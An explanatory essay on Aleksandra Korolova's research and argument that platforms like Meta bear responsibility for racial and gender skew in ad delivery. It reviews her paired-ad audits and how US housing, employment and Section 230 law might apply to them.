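# Aleksandra Korolova's argument that platforms are responsible for discrimination in ad delivery

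## What does Korolova argue, and what evidence is it built on?

Advertising pays for most popular internet services, and the companies that run them decide which users see each ad. US law forbids discrimination in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit. Public concern about online ads centred at first on advertisers. In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Since 2019, a series of audits has found evidence that the platform itself can also cause unequal treatment, even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone.

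Aleksandra Korolova, an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton University, co-wrote several of these audits, including the first to isolate the platform's role. She came to Princeton in 2022 from the University of Southern California and has also worked as a research scientist at Google and a privacy adviser at Snap, according to her Princeton biography.

### How an ad reaches a user

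An advertiser on Facebook supplies an ad creative (the text, headline and image) and a destination link. The advertiser also chooses an objective, such as views, clicks or sales, sets a budget, and picks an audience. Picking the audience is called ad targeting, and it determines which users are eligible to see the ad. The advertiser can define the audience by location or interests, or upload a list of specific people, which Facebook calls a Custom Audience.

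Most eligible users will never see the ad, because the budget runs out long before the audience does. Whenever a user opens the app and a slot comes free, the platform runs an auction among all the ads whose audiences include that user. This is ad delivery, the platform's choice of which eligible users actually see the ad, and the highest bidder does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses to rank the competing ads:

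Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is an estimate of how good the image and text are. The advertiser usually sets only an overall budget, and Meta bids for each user on the advertiser's behalf without reporting the individual bids. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning therefore controls every term in the formula. Meta's own *Bidding overview* for developers describes an "effective bid" that depends on the probability of getting the advertiser the desired result.

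For example, suppose a job ad has a bid of 2 and a quality score of 0.01, and the best rival ad has a total value of 0.05. For a user with a predicted 3% chance of clicking, the job ad is worth 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so it wins. For a user with a predicted 1% chance, it is worth 0.03, so it loses. The employer targeted both users. If predicted click rates are higher on average for men than for women, the ad's audience will lean male, even though the employer never specified gender.

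Researchers use the term "skew" for a difference in the demographic make-up of the audiences that identically targeted ads reach. Predicted relevance is one cause, and Corpus and Koenecke (2026) describe two others in *Into the Unknown*. The first is competition, which makes some groups more expensive to reach because other advertisers want them. The second is baseline engagement, which differs because some groups actually respond to ads more often than others.

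### The argument

Korolova and her co-authors make their case across several joint papers. Set out as a list, it runs:

1. Delivery is the platform's own act. Advertisers decide who may see an ad, and the platform decides who does.
2. Delivery can produce skew by race or gender without any discriminatory targeting.
3. Limits on targeting therefore cannot cure that skew.
4. The platform may therefore bear responsibility for the result.

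In a lawsuit over its ad tools, Facebook described advertisers as "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) called that claim misleading in *Discrimination through optimization*, because Facebook's auction determines who sees an ad.

Shortly before Ali and colleagues wrote their paper, Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, gender or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues argued that such restrictions don't change how the platform delivers ads and may even make delivery matter more, because an advertiser who can't narrow the audience ends up with a larger one, so the platform decides more of who sees the ad. Meta has since shifted even more of that choice to its own system. Under its Advantage+ tools, as the trade publication PPC Land describes them, the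 advertiser can supply little more than an objective, a budget, a country and some raw material for the ads, and Meta's system picks who sees which version.

No experiment can establish the last step on the list, because that step requires a legal or moral rule holding a company accountable for an outcome it may not have intended. Experiments can, however, test whether skew arises without discriminatory targeting and whether the platform's predictions cause it.

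### Skew on Facebook

In early 2019 this was still a hypothesis. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had sued Facebook over housing ads, and the company replied that the department had "no evidence" of its delivery systems' role in discrimination. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski, Miranda Bogen, Korolova, Alan Mislove and Aaron Rieke looked for evidence. Without access to Facebook's code or data, they signed up as ordinary advertisers, spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, and read the statistics that Facebook gives to any customer.

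Ali and colleagues first tested the effect of budget by running the same ad to the same audience at six daily budgets between $1 and $50. At very low budgets the people who saw it were over 55% men, and at high budgets under 45%. An earlier study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had suggested why: women cost more to reach, so a low-budget campaign loses the auctions for them. The result supports the larger argument by showing that delivery can be skewed without discriminatory targeting. But the immediate cause is other advertisers' spending, and a platform could fairly say that it made no judgement about the ad.

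To remove that cause, the researchers used what later work calls a paired-ad audit. They ran two or more ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and compared who saw each. Rival bids and the time of day affect all the ads alike, so a difference in who saw them has to come from the ads themselves and how the platform handles them.

An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and an ad about cosmetics reached one that was more than 90% female. The researchers then reduced both ads to a link and added the other parts back. With the link alone, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding audience and 40% of the cosmetics audience. Adding the text and headline changed these shares little, but adding the image restored the full gap.

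The timing of the gender gap did not fit the innocent explanation that Facebook merely responds to its users, showing the bodybuilder image to more men because men click on it. The gap was there from the start of the run, before users had much chance to react. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, while men and women kept clicking at about the same rates as before.

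A further experiment tested ads with images that people could not see. The researchers made five photographs of stereotypically male interest and five of stereotypically female interest 98% transparent, so that a person saw a white square but software could still read the image data. They ran these ads alongside the visible originals and some truly blank squares, all with the same headline, text and link. With all US users as the audience, the male-themed images reached about 60% men and the female-themed ones about 45%, with no detectable difference between the visible and transparent versions. In a smaller audience the gap shrank to 43% against 39% but remained statistically significant. Viewers could not have told the transparent images apart, so their reactions cannot have caused the difference. Ali and colleagues inferred that Facebook classifies images automatically and steers ads accordingly,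 although they did not know how the classifier works. This is the study's strongest evidence that the platform plays an active part.

Ads for jobs and housing raise legal questions that ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics mostly don't, and race matters there as well as gender. Facebook reports the gender of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used location as a stand-in. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload lists of white voters from one group of media markets and Black voters from another. They then inferred viewers' race from Facebook's report of where people saw the ad. They could not use the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside the chosen markets.

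Korolova and her coauthors advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different images, and targeted the same audience with every ad for 24 hours. In the most extreme cases, the people who were shown ads for lumber jobs were 72% white and 90% male, those shown ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those shown ads for taxi drivers were 75% Black. Housing ads skewed little by gender but a good deal by race, with audiences ranging from 51% to over 72% Black. A control ad that linked to Google and had nothing to do with housing also reached an audience that was about 72% Black. The ads that departed from the norm were therefore those for cheap houses to buy, which reached a markedly whiter audience than the control.

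The racial figures are less reliable for job ads than for housing ads. The researchers ran the housing ads again with the white and Black voters' markets swapped, so that a preference for cheap houses in one city would not be mistaken for a racial difference. They did not do this for the job ads, where all the white voters were in one set of markets and all the Black voters were in the other. Local demand for taxi drivers could therefore account for some of the racial gap. The gender figures do not have this problem.

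Ali and colleagues also acknowledged limits to their findings. Their lumber ads went mostly to white men, but other people's lumber ads might not. They could not tell which features of an ad produced the skew. They called skew in job and housing ads "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense", but did not claim that skew is wrong in itself. They had also asked Facebook to optimize most of these ads for clicks, so one could argue that the advertiser had asked for the skew.

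Evidence from working campaigns is scarcer. Corpus and Koenecke studied Google search ads that a US state agency ran in 2024 for a website to help people start businesses. The agency wanted an even split between men and women, but Google delivered the ads disproportionately to users it had labelled male. The case shows that an advertiser with inclusive aims can miss them in practice. With no paired ad for comparison, however, Corpus and Koenecke could not separate the effect of Google's predictions from that of competition, or from the possibility that more men typed in the relevant searches.

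### Colleges and the test for a difference

By 2023 Meta had begun to correct the delivery of housing, job and credit ads with its Variance Reduction System, which grew out of a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice. The system did not cover education ads. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) asked whether discrimination persisted in the delivery of those ads.

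Imana and colleagues needed pairs of ads that look equivalent to a user but that an algorithm trained on past behaviour might treat differently, so they matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted a large share of applicants. Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and for-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. The researchers hypothesised that Meta's system might give a Black user a higher relevance score for a for-profit college because other Black users had interacted with such colleges or been targeted by their advertising.

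Each audience held 15,000 white and 15,000 Black voters from North Carolina, again split by region so that a viewer's location indicated their race. This time the researchers ran every experiment twice, reversing the regions for the second run, a check that the 2019 job results lacked. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $50.

The audit measures skew by comparing two ads that run at the same time to the same people. If both reach an audience that is 60% Black, there is no delivery skew. Fewer white users may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have outbid the researchers for them, but those conditions affected both ads equally. In one pair from the later part of the audit, an ad for Colorado State University reached an audience that was 44% Black. The ad paired with it reached an audience that was 52% Black, and was for DeVry University, one of three for-profit colleges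 on a government list of schools sued or fined over deceptive marketing. Korolova and her coauthors attribute that difference of eight percentage points to the platform.

Chance could also produce a gap, so they apply a standard test for a difference in proportions:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the Black shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each ad, and s is the Black share of the combined audience. The denominator is the typical size of the difference between the two shares that chance alone would produce. A Z above 1.64 is significant at the 95% level in a one-sided test, which is a test only for skew in the predicted direction.

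If each ad had reached 100 people (an illustrative number), s would be 0.48, the denominator would be about 0.071, and Z would be 0.08 / 0.071, or about 1.1. Luck could easily explain a gap of that size in such a small sample. The real ads reached 1,678 and 1,690 people, which lowers the denominator to about 0.017 and gives a Z of about 4.6 from the rounded percentages. The published Z, calculated from the unrounded data, is 4.80.

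The DeVry comparison is open to the objection that the colleges themselves chose the pictures, which came from their own campaigns. In the core of the audit, the researchers avoided this problem by using neutral creatives, with a campus photograph or logo, no faces, and the same headline except for the college's name. They then repeated the comparison with realistic creatives, which showed a Black face for the for-profit college and a white face for the public one, as most of the colleges' own ads with people in them did. The table shows how many percentage points higher the Black share of the audience was for the for-profit ad than for the public one, in the original and the reversed regions, with Z in brackets.

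| Pair (for-profit / public) | Neutral creatives | Realistic creatives |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer / Colorado State | 6 (4.06) and 7 (4.58) | 10 (6.04) and 11 (6.33) |
| American InterContinental / Fort Hays State | 3 (2.07) and 2 (1.32) | 12 (7.32) and 13 (7.43) |
| Monroe / Arizona State | 4 (2.67) and 5 (3.05) | 9 (5.53) and 12 (6.77) |

With neutral creatives, the for-profit ad's audience had a larger Black share in all six experiments, and the difference was significant in five. The gaps are modest, much smaller than the lumberjack and taxi figures. When the researchers built their audiences from all of Florida and North Carolina instead of regions within one state, four of the six neutral comparisons were significant, and neither comparison for the American InterContinental pair was. The effect looks real for two of the pairs and doubtful for the third. Realistic pictures made every gap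 larger, which means that the advertiser's choices and the platform's predictions compound each other. In ordinary campaigns, it would be hard to say how much of the skew comes from each.

Even the neutral ads named a college and linked to its site, and Black users may know Strayer better or be more inclined to click on its ads. The authors concede that brand familiarity and alumni ties could play some role, and they tried to limit both by choosing non-elite colleges and users in states with no tie to the colleges' locations.

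### From skew to liability

Facebook usually responds to such findings by saying that its system tries to show people ads that will interest them. Korolova does not accept this as a defence. She told The Intercept (2021) that people's past clicks might well explain some skew, but that by following them "Facebook may be overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach" for the sake of its own business. She later told The Intercept (2024) that outsiders cannot tell a true preference from a bias in the training data, and that Facebook has the burden of proving which it is. She added that in some categories of advertising society has decided that "one should not let historical trends or preferences propagate into future actions", which implies that even an accurate prediction can be the wrong basis for delivering a housing ad.

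The legal claims in the joint papers have grown bolder, though somewhat unevenly. In 2019 Ali and colleagues left the full legal analysis to lawyers, but they wrote that the effects they had found "could introduce new liability for Facebook", and that Facebook's conduct during delivery might produce unlawful outcomes even if advertisers had acted lawfully.

Two years later, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) published *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, a study that controlled for job qualifications. They wrote that their work "does not advocate a position on the legal question", but they were referring only to whether the employer or the platform is responsible when the employer asks for clicks or applications and the platform's way of getting them produces skew. When the employer asks only to reach as many people as possible, they held the platform responsible.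 They also concluded that Facebook's algorithms "may be responsible for unlawful discriminatory outcomes".

By 2024 Korolova and her co-authors had dropped most of their earlier caution. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) wrote that Meta "should be under legal scrutiny" for its part in delivering education ads. They added that it may be liable for disparate impact, meaning discrimination through a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. Their slides presenting the audit state that Meta "may be in violation of education anti-discrimination law". They also described their evidence in stronger terms, as racial discrimination, whereas the 2019 paper had reported skew and called it only potentially discriminatory.

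Disparate impact doctrine is useful to the researchers because, from outside the platform, they can measure who saw an ad but not why. As they read it, the doctrine depends on the outcome and shifts the burden of justifying it to the platform, much as Korolova had proposed in the press. A significant Z would at most open such a case, since Meta could still offer a justification. The federal provision they cite is a weaker fit, because it bars race discrimination by schools that receive federal funding, and Meta is not a school. They say only that such protections "may apply to ad platforms", and also point to the broader District of Columbia Human Rights Act. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the plaintiffs in Equal Rights Center v. Meta now cite an academic study of paired college ads with the same design and findings.

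## Do the Fair Housing Act and Title VII reach a platform's delivery choices?

The federal education provision covers only recipients of federal funds, and the housing and employment laws also differ in whom they cover. The Fair Housing Act, the US law against discrimination in housing, mostly forbids certain acts, whoever commits them. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. The housing law therefore covers a company like Meta fairly easily, but the employment law may not, even if Meta's system delivers apartment ads and job ads in the same way.

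### Housing ads

The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to make, print or publish a housing ad that indicates a preference or limitation based on race, sex, religion or another protected trait. It is also unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of such a trait. Courts have read the Act to cover steering, which means directing people towards some neighbourhoods and away from others because of a protected trait.

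These provisions also apply to parties other than landlords. A newspaper that prints a landlord's discriminatory ad has published it, just as the landlord has. In April 2024 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, issued guidance on digital advertising. HUD (2024) noted that courts had already applied the Act to lenders, insurers, appraisers and a housing search website, and took the view that anyone who plays "a substantial role" in a discriminatory outcome can be liable. It cited thin authority for that view, only one Virginia trial court and one federal district court in Florida. The Act's section on mortgages and other real estate finance is also narrower, since it covers only those whose business includes such transactions.

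Which prohibition skewed delivery would violate is harder to say. Courts judge an ad by what it would indicate to an ordinary reader, and a photograph of a house with a neutral caption indicates nothing about race, while the people with a complaint never saw the ad. A HUD regulation fits better because it forbids selecting "media or locations" for housing ads in a way that denies segments of the market information because of a protected trait. Choosing whose phone displays an ad is much like choosing which streets get a leaflet. The "make unavailable" provision could also apply, but a person who misses an ad may still find the apartment on a listings site, so the provision's reach would depend largely on how much people rely on the ads.

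In its guidance, HUD treated delivery and targeting as separate sources of risk. In one example, a mortgage lender targets an entire metropolitan area to avoid redlining (withholding loans from minority neighbourhoods). The platform uses data such as income, past interactions with lending ads and the home purchases of friends and neighbours to predict who will engage with the ad, and as a result shows it only in the wealthier and whiter neighbourhoods. HUD thought this might violate the Act even though the lender intended the opposite. It also warned that restricting targeting options would not prevent discrimination in delivery, which is nearly the same as the third step of Korolova's argument.

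HUD cited two of her papers in the footnotes. It used the 2019 Facebook audit as evidence that an ad's text, images and destination link can influence who receives it. It cited Korolova's 2023 paper with Varun Nagaraj Rao, *Discrimination Through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, in a general note on how targeting can discriminate. As its title suggests, that paper concerns what advertisers do, so it adds little to the case against platforms. HUD's more striking step was to recommend that platforms test themselves with paired-ad audits, running pairs of equivalent housing ads at the same time and comparing the audiences.

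HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (April 2026) lists the guidance among eight documents withdrawn with effect from 17 September 2025. HUD told the public not to rely on any of them. Its stated reason for withdrawing all eight, which include guidance on assistance animals and criminal records, is that it now keeps guidance only if it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. HUD did not argue in the notice that the Act excludes ad delivery, and it said that conduct contrary to the Act's text remains subject to enforcement and that private parties can still sue within two years. The guidance was never binding, so withdrawing it did not formally change the law, but a plaintiff can no longer point to the agency's support for applying the Act to delivery.

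### Job ads

Title VII's ban on discriminatory job advertising is worded much like the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory housing advertising, but it applies only to an "employer, labor organization, employment agency" or a joint training committee. Facebook is an employer, but people who answer a Domino's job ad are applying to work for Domino's.

Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*, examined this question using an experiment some of them had run earlier. It simulated 1,000 web users, half set to male in Google's ad settings and half to female, who all browsed the same job-related pages. Google showed ads from a coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+" 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. Datta and colleagues concluded that a generic ad platform like Google's is still unlikely to be liable under Title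 VII, whatever it contributed to making an ad unlawful. They thought the Fair Housing Act was a more promising basis for liability, because its advertising ban applies to everyone.

In their 2021 study of job ads, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann took a broader view of Title VII, interpreting it as applying to the outcomes of ad delivery as well as to the actions of advertisers. This does not really answer Datta and colleagues, whose objection was about who can be a defendant. A law can cover skewed outcomes and still bind only employers. Imana and colleagues conceded that it is "unclear whether the scope of Title VII applies to ad platforms". Their conclusion is less careful, because it cites Datta and colleagues to support the claim that Facebook's delivery may violate anti-discrimination law, although that paper had leaned the other way on job ads.

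The law professor Pauline Kim is more optimistic about Title VII. In *Manipulating Opportunity* (2020), she argued that online intermediaries may be liable under it when their algorithms cause discriminatory effects in the labour market. But she expected plaintiffs to find it very hard to identify and prove such effects after the fact, so she preferred regulatory oversight to lawsuits.

A plaintiff would still have to fit the platform into one of Title VII's categories. The statute defines an employment agency as a person who regularly undertakes to procure employees for an employer, which describes a recruitment site better than a company that sells advertising for all kinds of products. A plaintiff could instead argue that the platform is an employer's agent, since the statute counts agents as employers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California held that a company selling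 applicant-screening software was not plausibly an employment agency, but allowed the claim that it was an agent to proceed because employers had allegedly delegated to it part of the job of rejecting applicants. Deciding who hears about a vacancy is further removed from hiring, so a court would have to extend the agency theory to cover ad delivery.

### Does skew just reflect qualifications?

If a Title VII claim got past this obstacle, the platform could respond to the 2019 results by arguing that most lumberjacks are men, so a system that targets qualified lumberjacks will mostly reach men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their 2021 audit to rule out this explanation.

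The researchers ran pairs of ads for real jobs with similar requirements, at companies or in industries whose workforces differ by gender. For example, delivering pizza for Domino's takes roughly the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers are male and over half of Instacart's are female. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, while the ads ran in North Carolina. If the platform shows the Instacart ad to relatively more women, differences in driving ability can't be the reason. The researchers kept the text and images gender-neutral and otherwise followed the 2019 paired-ad method.

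They tested ads for three kinds of job on Facebook and LinkedIn, with three audiences for each. The first tests used a "conversion" objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to act on the ad. They then repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, under which Facebook tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The table gives the number of tests in which the gender difference was statistically significant.

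| Job and women's share of existing workers | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: Instacart over 50%, Domino's 2% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer: Netflix 35% of technical staff, Nvidia 19% of all staff | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate: jewellery shops 62%, car dealers 17.9% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The Facebook result is strong. Ad delivery followed the makeup of the existing workforce, and the Z scores for the sales jobs were 11 or more, against a threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. The test assumes that each showing of an ad is independent of the others. Only Facebook could verify that, but the assumption would have to be badly wrong to explain scores so large.

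The evidence on LinkedIn is less certain. The single significant result is weak evidence of skew, since nine independent tests at this threshold would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time. But the tests could also have missed a moderate skew. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from the county where each person saw the ad, and LinkedIn withheld the county for between a third and nearly half of the showings. In one test of the driver ads, women made up 49% of the identifiable viewers for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. That gap is in the predicted direction, but with only 474 and 426 identifiable showings, its Z is about 1.6. In the same audience, the software ads showed almost no gap and the sales ads leaned the opposite way. The results show no consistent pattern, and LinkedIn's delivery does look different from Facebook's, but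 the audit did not show that it is free of skew.

Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed in seven of the nine tests that used the reach objective, in which the advertiser asked only for a large audience. This makes it harder for Facebook to say that it was just following the employer's instructions. The instructions do seem to matter, since the gap was narrower with reach than with the conversion objective for all three kinds of job. But Imana, Korolova and Heidemann argue that even with the conversion objective, a platform may have to prevent discriminatory delivery once an advertiser has declared that an ad is for a job, because the platform alone controls how the algorithm pursues the objective.

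How well this answers the defence depends on whether the jobs in each pair are equivalent. That is easy to accept for delivery drivers but less so for software engineers, because Netflix and Nvidia may want people with different specialisms. The audit also does not rule out that women are more interested in Instacart. But a platform that relied on this preference would have to give up the claim that it was matching people to jobs they are qualified for.

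Imana and colleagues mislabel the defence as a "bona fide occupational qualification". Under Title VII, that phrase refers to the rare case in which a job itself requires a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, as when a film needs an actress for a female role. The exception never covers race or colour, so it could not justify steering taxi jobs towards Black users. It doesn't cover ordinary skills either. An employer who requires delivery workers to be able to drive isn't choosing by sex. If such a requirement excludes more women than men, disparate-impact law applies, and the employer must show that the requirement is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The Fair Housing Act has no occupational exception of this kind. The mistake does little damage to the audit, which still measures whether differences in skill could explain the skew, but it does mean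 that a platform would have a broader defence for skill-based skew than the label suggests.

### What a plaintiff would have to prove

A disparate-impact claim proceeds in up to three steps. Under HUD's housing regulations, as HUD explained them in 2024, the plaintiff must first prove that a policy or practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. Title VII has a similar structure.

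In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that a plaintiff relying on a statistical disparity must identify a policy that causes it. A paired-ad audit is good evidence of causation because it can trace the skew to delivery. But the plaintiff would also have to name the practice, perhaps the use of predicted clicks to rank housing ads, and would probably need the platform's internal records to show that this practice caused the skew.

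The audits are weaker evidence of who lost out, because they compare two ads with each other and don't measure the gender or racial make-up of everyone who was eligible and online. Suppose a Domino's ad reaches an audience that is 40% female and an Instacart ad reaches one that is 55% female. If women were 55% of the available audience, the platform under-delivered the Domino's ad to women. If they were 40%, it delivered the Domino's ad proportionately and under-delivered the Instacart ad to men. The audit's results would be the same in both cases. They would still be good evidence that the algorithm responds to gender, but much weaker support for a woman who says that she missed a particular job.

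An audit that uses test ads also does not show that anyone suffered a real loss. Civil rights groups have long sent paired testers to landlords, and the Supreme Court has allowed testers to sue over false information they received about housing. But an auditor who buys ads has not been refused anything. A plaintiff would have to combine the audit with evidence that the platform treats real ads the same way and that real people missed housing or work as a result. Test ads therefore seem enough to justify an investigation or support a complaint, but probably not enough on their own to establish a discriminatory effect.

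If the burden did shift, the platform would point to its interest in showing people relevant ads and giving advertisers value for money, which a court might well accept as legitimate. The plaintiff could again use the 2021 audit, this time to dispute that skew in job or housing ads is *necessary* to that interest. The audit found less skew on the same platform when ads used the reach objective, and it found no consistent skew in job ads on LinkedIn. These findings don't prove that a workable alternative exists, since reach ads may bring in fewer applicants and LinkedIn has different users.

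A plaintiff might also allege disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. HUD took the view that this includes basing a decision on the trait or a close proxy for it, even when a machine-learning system makes the decision. Under this theory, a platform that used gender to predict clicks on job ads could risk liability even if it meant women no harm. The audits cannot establish whether platforms do this, because they do not show which data the algorithm uses.

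### Federal enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instructing agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent they include disparate-impact liability. According to the National Law Review, the order also required the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to review every pending matter that relied on that theory.

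Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that an internal EEOC memo in September told staff to close nearly all charges based solely on unintentional discrimination by the end of the month, and to send the workers letters permitting them to sue. Leah Cross, an Amazon driver, challenged the policy and lost in November because the judge found that she had no standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025). The judge noted that she could still sue her employer under Title VII, a point that Bricker Graydon's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over EEOC's Dismissal of Disparate Impact Claims* stresses to employers. Title VII still allows disparate impact claims, but workers now have to pay for their own investigations. That is a heavy burden in ad delivery cases, because the important evidence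 is inside the platform and most people never learn which ads they missed.

HUD has moved in the same direction. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that a September 2025 HUD memo gave priority to cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to rescind its disparate-impact regulations, including the burden-shifting test. The rule was still a proposal in late April, when Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that, without agency regulations, courts would have to decide when disparate-impact claims are viable. They could still rely on *Inclusive Communities*, because an agency cannot repeal a Supreme Court decision.

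Education ads have the least protection. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, note that the department may still infer intentional discrimination from different outcomes. But private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate-impact claims in the department's place, as they can under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled out such suits under Title VI in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

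That leaves private plaintiffs and the states. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, employment and education, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). State law may not be secure either. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that the April 2025 order also asked the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the disparate-impact standard.

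## Does Section 230 protect a platform from claims about delivery?

A claim against a platform may fail even if a civil rights law covers ad delivery, because online services have a defence that newspapers lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides that no online service shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue whoever wrote it, but not Facebook. The section overrides inconsistent state and local law. Congress exempted a few areas of federal law, including criminal law and intellectual property, but not civil rights law.

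### Two tests

Many courts use a three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The defence succeeds if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim would treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker; and
3. the information at issue came from another information content provider.

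Meta clearly meets the first condition. The dispute is over whether choosing who sees an ad counts as publishing it, and whether a claim about that choice concerns information the advertiser provided.

Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, so a website and its users can both be providers of the same content. The Ninth Circuit applied this to discrimination in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. It required users to answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, and used the answers to decide which listings each person could see. The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content, and so loses its protection, if it "contributes materially" to what makes the conduct illegal. Offering a neutral tool is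 not a material contribution. For example, the court said that a housing site that lets users filter emails by their own criteria would stay immune even if some users screened out a race or a sex, as long as the site did not require discriminatory criteria.

Both sides can cite *Roommates.com*. The site lost protection partly because of how it sorted listings, which is similar to what an ad platform does in delivery. But it sorted them by answers about protected traits that it had required users to give.

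### The platform's case

In *Onuoha v. Facebook*, an early lawsuit over housing ads, Facebook argued that if anyone had broken civil rights law, it was the advertisers, MediaPost reported. Meta has since argued that lawsuits over ad delivery also try to hold it liable as the publisher of other people's ads.

This argument is serious because the landlord writes the ad and Meta shows it as written. Publishers routinely decide where an ad appears and who sees it, and a service with more content than any user could read has to choose what to show. Appeals courts have accepted this reasoning for recommendation algorithms. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families sued over Facebook's promotion of Hamas content, and the Second Circuit treated choosing who sees content as an ordinary editorial decision. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in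 the Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because sorting and arranging posts is publishing, even when software does it.

The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), where a website's recommendations and notifications had put a drug buyer in touch with a dealer. The court held that these features were tools for helping users communicate, not content in themselves. A platform could describe ad ranking the same way, since it applies the same auction formula to ads for apartments and ads for shoes.

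A print precedent also helps the platform, even though the newspaper in that case lost. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from arranging job ads in columns by sex, which is probably the nearest print equivalent to skewed delivery. But the order held the newspaper responsible as a publisher, and Section 230 rules out that kind of responsibility for online services.

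The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of a "blackout challenge", and she died attempting it. The court held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's information, did not apply. By that reasoning, Section 230 would not cover ad delivery either. A platform might then argue that the First Amendment protects its choices, but the newspaper in *Pittsburgh Press* made that argument and lost.

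None of these recommendation cases was about discrimination. The plaintiffs in *Force* and *M.P.* blamed the platform for spreading dangerous posts, whereas the complaint about delivery is that some people did not get to see a harmless ad, such as one for a flat. The platform can reply that Section 230 covers "any information", harmful or not. The answer depends on whether a court looks at what the platform was doing, which was arguably publishing, or at where the harm came from.

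### Upturn's reply

Upturn (2018), a Washington nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, filed a brief in *Onuoha* as an amicus, an outsider offering the court its views. The brief disputed the same "wholly responsible" line that the 2019 audit later criticised. Aaron Rieke and Miranda Bogen, who wrote the brief with Logan Koepke, were also among Korolova's co-authors on the audit.

Upturn argued that delivery is Facebook's own conduct, for which it can be liable. It made a separate argument about Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people and finds many more who resemble them. Upturn argued that Facebook creates the new audience itself, and that if the audience excludes a protected group, Facebook has materially contributed to a violation.

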